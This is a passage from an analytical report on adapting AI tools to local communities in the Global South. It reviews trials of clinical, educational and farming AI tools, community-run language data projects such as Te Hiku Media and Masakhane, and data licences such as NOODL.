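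The tool did improve the officers' records. Reviewers assessed the notes from 2,000 consultations and were significantly more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. The model cost about four cents per patient, while average spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. That saving exceeds the model's running cost, but may not cover the cost of building and maintaining the software.

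AI Consult used OpenAI's general model GPT-4o, with instructions that aligned it with Kenyan treatment guidelines. This light adaptation seems to have produced mostly suitable advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert, and rated its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 percent. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of the cases and partly in another 57 percent. The experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 72 percent. The main problem was therefore probably how officers used the advice, which improving the model's knowledge of Kenya would not fix.

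Working with the officers might fix it. Penda's first version of the tool, from February 2024, gave feedback only when an officer asked for it. After an internal safety audit of 100 cases, Penda redesigned the tool to give feedback automatically without producing too many alerts, and worked with officers to increase its use. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) then studied the new version while Penda was actively encouraging its use. Officers who had the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. In the later trial, nobody offered extra incentives or enforced the tool's use.

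This is the closest any of these trials comes to showing that results depended on continuing local support. But the two studies measured different outcomes, and officers can make fewer errors without a detectable change in how many patients recover within two weeks. Penda also audits its officers' work regularly, which leaves less room for improvement than in a typical public clinic. A fairer test would give every officer the tool but assign only some to receive regular feedback on the alerts they ignored.

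### Co-designed chatbots in China

PreA is a chatbot that interviews hospital patients before they see a specialist and gives the specialist a summary. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), Tao, Zhou and colleagues describe developing it with 120 patients and relatives, 36 community health workers, 38 nurses and 15 physicians from 11 Chinese provinces. They then tested it with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. One group of patients used PreA independently, another used it with an assistant's help, and a third did not use it.

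Consultations averaged 4.41 minutes without PreA and 3.14 minutes with it, a reduction of 29 percent. In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) points out that patients also spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time went up, and that shortening a consultation that was already so brief is not necessarily an improvement. Specialists rated the coordination of care about two points higher with PreA on a five-point scale. But without PreA they received only the patient's age and sex beforehand, so almost any summary would have been an improvement.

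Having a human assistant made no difference to the results. PreA therefore worked without human support during use, after thorough work with local people beforehand. The developers froze it before the first patient enrolled, so by the definitions used here it was a one-time adaptation. The assistants helped patients use the chatbot but did not correct its answers, so the trial did not test whether continued correction would have improved it.

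Before the trial, Tao and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to comparing two kinds of local work. They recorded 515 consultations in rural clinics and urban health centres in the same provinces, and further trained a copy of PreA on the transcripts. Both versions then interviewed 300 simulated patients, and experts rated the resulting reports from 1 to 5 without knowing which version had written them.

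| Part of the report | Co-designed PreA | Same model after training on local consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Choice of tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The extra training made PreA worse because the recordings contained the habits of overworked clinicians. The retrained copy gave no diagnosis in 30 percent of cases, failed to suggest necessary tests in 39 percent, and picked up an unfriendly tone. Making a model more like local practice can therefore make it less useful to local patients. Teams that collect local data need someone who can tell which parts of it the model should copy.

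Tao and colleagues conclude that co-design is a better strategy than passively collecting local data. Basu considers this a hypothesis for later trials to test, since the result comes from simulated patients, not the trial itself. The same panel of experts had helped to refine PreA, so their standards may have favoured it even though they did not know which version they were marking. More importantly, the experiment had no version without co-design. An ordinary GPT-4o mini, the model PreA is built on, might have scored nearly as well with a page of sensible instructions.

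The same research group ran a second trial, which tested whether short videos on how to talk to a chatbot helped people use it. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) enrolled 2,113 people in 11 provinces and randomly assigned who would watch the videos beforehand. Everyone used the co-designed chatbot, P&P Care, so the trial did not test the effect of co-design. Reviewers read the conversations and scored people's awareness of their health needs at 2.95 out of 5 with the videos and 2.34 without. The videos helped people aged 40 and over the most, but rural residents gained less than urban ones.

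The pilots for P&P Care provide better evidence about local work. In mountainous parts of Sichuan and Chongqing, only 4 of 10 people finished a consultation because of poor connections. The developers then made the chatbot work partly offline and adapt to slow networks, and in later technical tests 98 percent of consultations finished. One round of testing in these areas was enough to find the problem, which a pilot in Beijing would not have revealed.

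### How much local work each tool had

| Tool | Local adaptation beforehand | Support during the trial | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | One day of teacher training, with country and grade named in prompts | Teachers planned and led lessons, and monitors looked after devices | Maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
| Copilot, Nigeria | Content that followed the national curriculum | A teacher coordinated each session | Scores up 0.31 on a test of English, AI and digital skills |
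| AI Consult, Kenya | Instructions based on Kenyan guidelines, after an earlier version in the same clinics | Penda's usual audits, with no extra push to use the tool | Better records, but no significant change in treatment failure |
| PreA, China | Co-design with more than 200 people in 11 provinces | An assistant for one of the two groups that used it | Consultations 29% shorter, with or without the assistant |

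The most heavily adapted tool did not clearly do better than the others, but the table is not enough to tell whether adaptation helps. Shorter consultations cannot be compared with higher maths scores, and the tools also differ in subject, country and model.

### Farming trials without results yet

The figures available for farm advice are mostly satisfaction ratings, like those Collis and colleagues collected. Two large trials of FarmerChat should eventually show whether such advice changes what farmers do and earn. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes one in 600 Kenyan villages. The researchers will install the app in half of the villages and follow about 3,000 farmers over two seasons. In half of the villages in each group, farmers will watch a video of a local farmer, meant to encourage new ways of working. The trial runs until March 2027.

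The other trial runs until January 2028 in 317 Ethiopian villages and varies the role of local people. Abate and colleagues plan to compare three groups of villages (*Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, 2026). In the first, government farm advisers learn to use FarmerChat. In the second, they also introduce it to farmers, and the third group gets neither the training nor the introductions. If the farmers whom advisers introduce to the app do much better, that will be good evidence for one kind of local support, in which advisers encourage people to use the app but don't correct what it tells them.

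A third trial, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, covers 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria. Every farmer in the study can use the AI tool in the local language, so the trial will not measure the effect of the tool itself or of its translation.

### Writing with AI suggestions

A tool could raise test scores and still change how people express themselves. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) looked for such an effect in a controlled experiment with 118 Indian and American participants, reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. The researchers set writing tasks meant to bring out cultural practices and values, and randomly assigned participants to write with or without AI suggestions. Divided by nationality and by whether they saw suggestions, the participants formed four groups averaging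 about 30 people each. The researchers then analysed the essays and a log of how each person wrote.

The AI suggestions saved Americans more effort than Indians, who had to do more work to get a similar benefit. The suggestions also shifted Indians' writing towards Western styles. Participants were randomly assigned to see the suggestions, so differences between Indians who choose to write with AI and those who don't are unlikely to explain the shift. Unlike the survey experiments on models, this experiment shows AI influencing what people wrote, including about their own culture.

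Agarwal and colleagues call this concrete evidence of "AI colonialism", but the experiment is too small to support that claim. The participants came from only two countries, so we can't tell whether other groups would drift in the same direction or as far. The experiment also does not show whether Indians keep the new style when they write without AI.

The experiment used AI from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. Telling even an older model that the writer was Indian might also reduce the drift, since naming a country often brings a model's survey answers closer to local ones. Researchers could test both possibilities by repeating the experiment with a current model and adding a group in which the model is given that instruction. If the drift persisted in that group, developers would have a stronger reason to involve Indian writers in building the tool; otherwise, the one-sentence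 instruction would be enough to fix it.

### The missing comparison

None of these trials compares a tool that local people keep correcting with the same tool adapted once by its developers and then left unchanged. Most compare a tool with no tool, and even a large trial of that kind cannot show whether continued local correction improves results for users.

A trial that compares a lesson planner with no planner can't show how much of the benefit comes from the continuing work of the planner's standing team of teachers. Suppose such a trial finds that the planner raises scores by 0.30 standard deviations. The team's work adds almost nothing if a copy of the planner without the team would have raised scores by 0.28, but it accounts for most of the benefit if the copy would have raised them by only 0.10.

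These trials were also too short for an adaptation to go out of date. The Nigerian programme lasted six weeks, the one in Sierra Leone lasted nine, and Penda enrolled patients for twelve. The curriculum or the treatment guidelines are unlikely to change much in that time, so a tool would have been almost the same with or without a standing team.

A trial that compared the two would have to be large as well as long, because results probably differ less between two versions of a tool than between having the tool and not having it. With 317 villages, the Ethiopian trial can detect effects of about 0.17 to 0.19 standard deviations. Detecting effects half that size would take about four times as many villages, or nearly 1,300, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect size. Few funders would pay for a trial that large to answer a question about maintenance.

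A cheaper trial could measure the quality of the work instead of its final results. At Penda, 2,000 consultations were enough to show that records had improved, but more than 9,000 patients were too few to tell whether treatment failures had fallen. Every few months, independent teachers could mark a sample of lesson plans from districts with and without a standing team. In a third group of districts, an engineer could update the planner without consulting local teachers, to test whether local involvement matters or only the updates. The trial would not show whether pupils learn more, but if the plans from all three groups stayed equally good through a change of curriculum, it would be hard to justify paying for the standing team.

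## Records of community-run projects

No trial has yet tested what a standing local team adds to an AI service, but several organizations have tried to set up something similar. In some places a community collects and controls its own data. Elsewhere a funder pays for many local projects at once, or a company asks the people who use its product for feedback. Most of what we know about these arrangements comes from grant notices, licences and the organizations' own histories.

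| Project | Who decides | Who is paid | Who controls the result | Funding | Delivered by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media, New Zealand | An organization that five Māori tribes own | Its staff | The organization, as guardian | A series of government grants, one lasting seven years | A speech archive, a transcription tool, a synthetic voice, an app |
| Masakhane, across Africa | Member researchers | Few people at first, more since grants began | Mostly anyone, through open release | Volunteer time, then grants | Translation benchmarks for over 30 languages |
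| LINGUA Africa | Four funding partners choose the projects | The 26 winning organizations | Anyone, through open licences | Grants of up to about $250,000 plus computing | The list of winners |
| Anthropic and Teach For All | Anthropic, after hearing from teachers | Teachers get access to Claude, with no mention of pay | Anthropic controls Claude | No end date announced | Training sessions, an online community, some classroom tools |

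### A radio station with its own speech software

Te Hiku Media runs a Māori radio station, online television and a software team in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. Five iwi (tribes), represented by trustees, own it jointly. It traces its history to 1990 in its *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022). It has recorded many elders who spoke the Māori of the region. In 2013 it met with elders and other native speakers to settle its purpose, which they defined as passing on the Māori of their homelands. The native speakers who discussed the language's future were over 75, according to Waatea News' *Papa Reo digital vision wins science fund backing* (2019).

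Staff developed the speech software because they had thousands of hours of recordings and found transcribing them by hand laborious. With a government grant in 2018, they began teaching computers to recognize Māori. The work led to Kaituhi, which transcribes Māori audio automatically, and the first synthetic Māori voice. According to RNZ's *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori* (2019), the government then awarded Te Hiku Media and a partner, Dragonfly Data Science, NZ$13 million over seven years for a larger language platform called Papa Reo.

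Of these projects, this one comes closest to sustained collaboration. The organization has paid staff, answers to the tribes whose speech it records, and can change both the data and the software. It had existed for 28 years before it took up speech recognition, so it is unlikely to disappear when one grant ends. The software team's future is less certain, because the seven-year grant should be ending about now and the 2023 award described in MBIE's *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, a New Zealand government page, is for a different system that would analyse Māori and English text about climate resilience.

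Te Hiku Media's account gives no error rate for Kaituhi and no number of users, so it doesn't show how good the tools are. Accuracy was only part of the aim. The elders wanted their language to survive, and a somewhat worse transcription tool that the tribes control might serve that aim better than an excellent one owned by a foreign company.

### Masakhane's volunteers and their data

Masakhane started as a network of volunteer researchers. A Carnegie Endowment study (2024) describes it as a distributed organization that aims to advance language technology for Africa. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) reported translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, with human evaluation for about a third of them. Some contributors had no formal training in the field. This was a substantial result for a network with little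 money, since a company would have had trouble hiring speakers of so many languages at once.

However, the volunteers did not control the text they relied on. Much of it came from JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses publications in more than 300 languages. A legal audit later found that the collection violated the terms of the website it came from, and the archive that hosted it took it down. Te Hiku Media avoided this problem by starting with its own recordings, but few communities have decades of radio recordings to use.

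Masakhane has since begun distributing money from outside funders. In January 2026 its African Languages Hub asked for proposals to build datasets in 50 languages, with support from Google.org, the Gates Foundation and development funders in Britain and Canada, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026). Earlier grants from the Lacuna Fund had supported a Masakhane translation project and KenCorpus, a collection of data in Kenyan languages. The Lacuna Fund wrote that the KenCorpus team planned to work with selected native speakers and have students collect and label the data. Grants make it possible to pay people for such work, but they also give funders a say over how the results can be used.

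### Twenty-six grants, and several announcements

LINGUA Africa is the Hub's joint programme with the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. It received more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85 percent of them from Africa, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane names 26 grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). The partners chose 26, about 3 percent.

The winners listed on Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* cover more than 50 languages and include a Kinyarwanda tutor for community health workers in Rwanda, legal help in Chichewa for women and girls in Malawi, and a collection of Tanzanian Sign Language. Of the 26 lead organizations, 21 are based in Africa and the other five are in the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates.

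We can't tell who makes a project's decisions from where its lead organization is based. Ushahidi, listed under Kenya, leads a project on Tonga, Tjwao and Doma, languages spoken in and around Zimbabwe. It may well have strong partners there. The programme required applicants from outside Africa to show a meaningful partnership with African institutions or communities where relevant, but a partner's role can range from vetoing decisions to only having its logo on the website.

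Microsoft suggests a maximum of $50,000 in cash for a project that creates data, $100,000 for one that develops a model or tool, and $250,000 for one that puts a tool into use. Projects can also get credits worth $50,000 to $400,000 for Microsoft's and Google's cloud computing services. Some support consists only of computing, according to the Masakhane African Languages Hub's award notice, *Announcement successful applicants*. A team can use computing credits to train a model, but not to pay a farmer for an afternoon of recording or a nurse for checking translations.

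If every winner received $250,000 in cash, the programme would cost $6.5 million. New Zealand's grant for Papa Reo alone was worth roughly US$8 million at the time. Small grants spread over many languages may still be the right choice where almost no data exists, since the first hundred hours of recordings probably add more than the next hundred. The call for applications offers no money for upkeep after a grant is spent, so a LINGUA project is a one-time adaptation unless the host organization finds further funding.

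Funders can also duplicate each other's work. Four of the 26 projects list Chichewa, and *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports a separate initiative for the same language in Malawi. The overlap is not necessarily wasteful, because a legal service and a farming service need different vocabulary, but their teams could easily record similar everyday speech twice if nobody coordinates them. The separate initiative started in June 2026 and the LINGUA awards followed in August, so it is too early to expect results from either.

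Togo has asked its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for AI models that reflect the country's languages. Barker (2026), in *Africa's AI challenge*, quotes an organization that calls this a "blueprint" for developing nations. That claim is hard to judge from the request alone. Citizens deciding whether to contribute would want to know who will own the recordings, whether foreign companies can use them, and whether contributors will be paid.

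The largest promise so far came in September 2026, when 60 organizations set a five-year goal of making AI usable for an estimated 3.4 billion people in their own languages and by voice. Masakhane signed, as did Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The signatories set this target before agreeing on structure and governance, which they will work out over the following year, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026).

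### Teachers who advise a company

Anthropic (2026) announced in January that it would provide Claude and training to educators in Teach For All. This network of independent organizations in 63 countries works with under-resourced schools and has more than 100,000 teachers and alumni. Over 530 educators attended the first series of six live training sessions in November 2025, and more than 1,000, about 1 percent of the network, joined an online community.

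Members of a smaller group, Claude Lab, can give feedback more directly. They get Claude Pro, a paid version, to test ideas in their teaching, and they meet with Anthropic's staff every month. More than 200 people applied within four days. Teach For All calls this arrangement "reciprocal influence", in which teachers adapt the tools to their own classes and influence how Anthropic develops Claude.

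A teacher in Liberia with no experience of AI made an interactive climate curriculum within weeks of joining. Another, in Bangladesh, built a maths game for pupils in grades 6 and 7, more than half of whom struggled with basic numeracy. Teachers who make their own tools can fit them to a particular class, which the mathematics teacher in Karnataka thought AI could not do by itself. But neither organization reports whether the pupils learned more, and these teachers may be among the most enthusiastic in the network.

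The teachers' influence on Claude is harder to assess. Neither announcement gives an example of a change Anthropic made because of a teacher's advice, although both date from early in the programme. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing what teachers asked for, what it changed and what it declined to change. Even if this showed that teachers had influence, they would still not control the model. If a new version of Claude got worse at Bengali, for instance, they could report the problem every month but could not fix it.

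Such a programme might still do more good than a community-run dataset, because an improvement to Claude reaches every classroom that uses it. Te Hiku Media fully controls its tools, but far fewer people use them.

### What a licence can control

The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are the usual statement of what Indigenous peoples should be able to expect from others who use their data. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles are a response to the older FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet every FAIR requirement while the people it describes have no say in its use.

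For a collection of recorded speech, collective benefit would mean that the speakers' community gets something useful, such as a transcription tool. Authority to control means that the community can refuse a use. Responsibility means that whoever uses the recordings explains how that use supports the community and helps its members develop skills. Ethics means that people's rights and well-being come first at every stage, including in later uses that nobody foresaw when the recordings were made. CARE has no legal force of its own, so communities use licences and contracts to apply it.

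Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga Licence is named after the Māori concept of guardianship, and the organization describes itself as the guardian, not the owner, of the recordings it holds. It does not release them openly, and it judges each request to use them by Māori custom. Any benefit must go back to the people the data came from. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, a government innovation lab uses the licence by default for content that draws on Māori knowledge, with Te Hiku Media's permission. A developer cannot tell in advance whether a given use will be acceptable, and Te Hiku Media expects to keep revising the licence.

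The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), which African legal scholars and data researchers launched in 2024, sets out more of its terms in advance. In *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, Tarkowski (2026) explains that it builds on the Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work under standard conditions. Under NOODL, the conditions depend on where the user is. The licence treats a country as developing unless the World Bank classifies it as high-income.

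DhoNam, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about five million people in Kenya speak, is the only dataset to use the NOODL licence so far. The table applies the licence's terms to three imaginary companies that want to train speech software on DhoNam. It also draws on the summary in *NOODL* by CIPIT, a research centre in Nairobi that helped write the licence.

| Company's location | What it owes before use | Other conditions |
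|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Nothing | Credit the contributors, share any new version under the same licence, keep the data within developing countries |
| China | Nothing | The same as for the Kenyan company |
| United States | A benefit that the dataset's provider has specified | Credit the contributors, add no further restrictions, respect the community's rights |

The benefit can be money, computing power, training or a role in building the system. The licence has no general ban on commercial use, so a Kenyan start-up can sell what it makes. An accompanying split sheet records who contributed to the dataset, in what role, and what percentage of the work they did.

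If the American company pays $20,000 and the sheet credits 500 speakers with half the work, each speaker would get $20. The community might then prefer to ask for something it can share, such as a year of computing for the university that built the dataset.

The original licence's most obvious flaw is that it treats China like Kenya, even though some of the largest AI companies are Chinese. Lelapa AI, an African research lab, wrote a variant called the Esethu licence that distinguishes only between Africa and everywhere else. This fixes the flaw, but it gives a non-profit in Bangladesh the same terms as Google.

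Enforcement is a more serious problem. A company that trains a model on the recordings does not have to publish them, and the finished model may show no clear trace of any one dataset. Even if the community found out, it would need money for a lawsuit, possibly in another country. Tarkowski notes that the licence's creators hope to address part of this through outreach and education. That could work with a university or a company that cares about its reputation, but probably not with a firm that never intended to ask for permission.

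Licences also conflict with grant conditions. According to Chijioke Okorie, one of NOODL's designers, funders of African datasets typically require release under CC0, which gives up nearly all rights. LINGUA Africa expects its projects to contribute openly licensed resources. A project that charged American companies for access might well fail to meet that condition, although NOODL's designers consider their licence a form of open licensing. Once a community releases data under a standard open licence, it loses the authority to refuse particular uses, even if the funder supports CARE.

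The funders have a reasonable case. Open data is easy to find and combine, and a tiny language may need every developer it can get. If a restrictive licence leads a company to leave a language out of its next model, the speakers lose more than the company does. Okorie and Melissa Omino, NOODL's other designer, reply that equal terms favour whoever has the most computing power, so a foreign product can take over the market before any local one is ready. Which effect is larger probably depends on the language. Swahili is a large enough market for its speakers to bargain with companies, but there may be no company willing to negotiate over Tjwao.

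### Participation for show

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of participation. People participate through work when they label data or correct a model's mistakes, often without knowing it. They participate through consultation when a designer asks for their views at certain points in a project. In participation as justice, people have lasting relationships with designers and share power over the design. Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organization presents one of the weaker kinds as though it gave people power.

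An advocacy project called An AI of Our Own mapped projects that use AI for cultural heritage in the Global South and tried to measure how often communities direct them. It reports in its slides, *AI in the Developing World*, that only 14 percent came close to genuine community direction, meaning that communities had started the project, supplied their own data and benefited directly. Another 40 percent offered the public access to information and called that community involvement. The slides do not give the number of projects or explain who judged them, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The group also promotes community-led work, which may have made its judgments stricter.

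Weak participation can be honest if a project describes it accurately. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) uses Masakhane and the Māori data movement as case studies and distinguishes participation meant to improve a model's performance or a design process from participation that helps a group work out what it wants. A company that only wants to know why its software mishears Dholuo can pay speakers for corrections, as long as it does not call them partners. That is not enough when the question is whether to build the software at all. Te Hiku Media's elders discussed the future of their language years before anyone began work on speech recognition, whereas the teachers in Claude Lab joined after Claude existed.

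### Who speaks for a community

At workshops, the people who had worked on the Dholuo dataset chose its licence. This is unusually democratic for a dataset, but they were a small group working with a university, choosing on behalf of five million speakers. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*, a summary of a conference session, reports that Omino separates "language communities", who keep a language alive, from "data communities", who build datasets. A farmer who speaks Dholuo is part of the language community but may not know that anyone is building a dataset.

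The people who come to such workshops are likely to be educated, live near a town and speak both English and the local language. They may not want the same things as their neighbours. A linguist might value a record of old words, while a market trader might want an app that understands current slang. The Carnegie Endowment argues more broadly that data projects connect communities whose interests often conflict, and that outsiders overlook this when they treat the Global South as a single block.

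Existing institutions solve part of the problem. The five tribes already had trustees, so Te Hiku Media did not have to create a body to represent its speakers. Yet 84 percent of the tribes' members live outside the region, and their needs may differ from those of the elders who attended the meeting in 2013. The organization put its archive online partly to reach these distant members. Where no legitimate body exists, a project can at least record whom it consulted and who was missing, and limit its claims accordingly.

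Local control can also be unjust. A committee from the largest dialect group may treat other dialects as incorrect, and elders may exclude the knowledge of women or a lower caste. The builders of the services in India and Africa had not looked for this kind of bias, and a local committee from the dominant group would have little reason to look for it.

Outside funders can help here because they do not depend on the local majority. One LINGUA grant went to HausaNLP, a Nigerian group, for speech software that covers four dialects of Hausa instead of just the standard one. The software uses adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the main model unchanged. Each dialect can have its own adapter, so its speakers do not need speakers of the other dialects to agree on which words are correct. This helps only groups that somebody has noticed, so the smallest minorities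 may still need a guaranteed seat on the committee or the right to withdraw their recordings.

### Who does the work, and who can change the model

Several of these projects rely on donated time. Togo has asked its citizens for contributions, Masakhane grew through volunteers, and Teach For All's members are teachers with classes to prepare. Unpaid participation tends to exclude the people whose needs are hardest to meet, because those with free time and a good internet connection can contribute the most.

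Paying contributors can be inexpensive. Recording 500 speakers for two hours each at $5 an hour would cost $5,000, a tenth of the largest suggested cash grant for a LINGUA data project. Expert work costs more because it has to continue. A teacher who spends one day a week correcting lesson plans at $20 a day would cost about $1,000 a year, and a state might need dozens of these teachers. These rates are invented, but they suggest the difficulty is committing to a small expense for a long time, which project grants are badly suited to. Some volunteers would object to being paid because they see the work as a duty to their language, so a project can make payment optional.

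Suresh, Tseng and colleagues object in *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) that even well-paid, representative groups have little power over a general model. Its developers build it for thousands of uses, so they have no particular community to consult, and one group's advice is hard to apply without affecting everyone else. If developers instead leave participation to each application, local people can make only superficial changes to a system whose main features others have already fixed.

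Suresh and colleagues propose working at a layer in between, which they call the "subfloor". It would hold data, rules and methods of oversight for one field, such as clinical care or journalism, and many applications could share it. For schools in Karnataka, it might include a glossary of Kannada terms from the textbooks, the required lesson format and a set of test requests that teachers maintain. Any company's lesson planner could use them, and teachers would not have to start again whenever a better model came out. The proposal would give local groups something durable to control, but it depends on companies choosing to use what those groups produce.

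Te Hiku Media responded by building more of the technology itself. It points out that uploading material to Google's services gives Google the right to create derivative works, possibly including models that it then sells. In 2021 it therefore released Whare Kōrero, an app that brings together the country's tribal radio stations while letting each one control its own content. The stations still use popular social media to reach their audiences and direct them to the app, because they would have lost listeners by becoming completely independent.

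### What project records leave out

These records are most reliable about output, because anyone can check whether a dataset exists, how many hours it contains and whether it is still available. They also provide some evidence about durability. Te Hiku Media's decades of work show that an organization rooted in a community can outlast several generations of technology, whereas 402 of the 405 web addresses that the Congolese Radio Corpus relied on no longer work. A file can also stay online for years without anyone opening it, and An AI of Our Own found that most of the projects it mapped were static archives with no answer to who would use them.

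These records are much weaker evidence about benefit. None of these projects reports comparing people who use its tools with similar people who do not. The accounts also come mainly from the organizations themselves or their funders, who have good reasons to describe a success. We would probably never hear about a Māori radio station that spent its grant on speech software that did not work, or about a teacher who joined Claude Lab and gave up after two weeks. Sloane and colleagues suggest a searchable database of failed attempts at participation, which would help, though few organizations will want to be the first to list a failure.

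LINGUA Africa's partners could produce better evidence because they have records of more than 800 applications. In three years they could publish what happened to all 26 projects, including the ones that stopped, and check which datasets still have somebody correcting them. They could also follow the 26 applicants who came closest to winning a grant. If half of those had built similar tools without the money, the grants would have achieved less than a list of finished projects suggests. With so few projects, the comparison could detect only a large difference, but it would include failures that project teams are unlikely to report.
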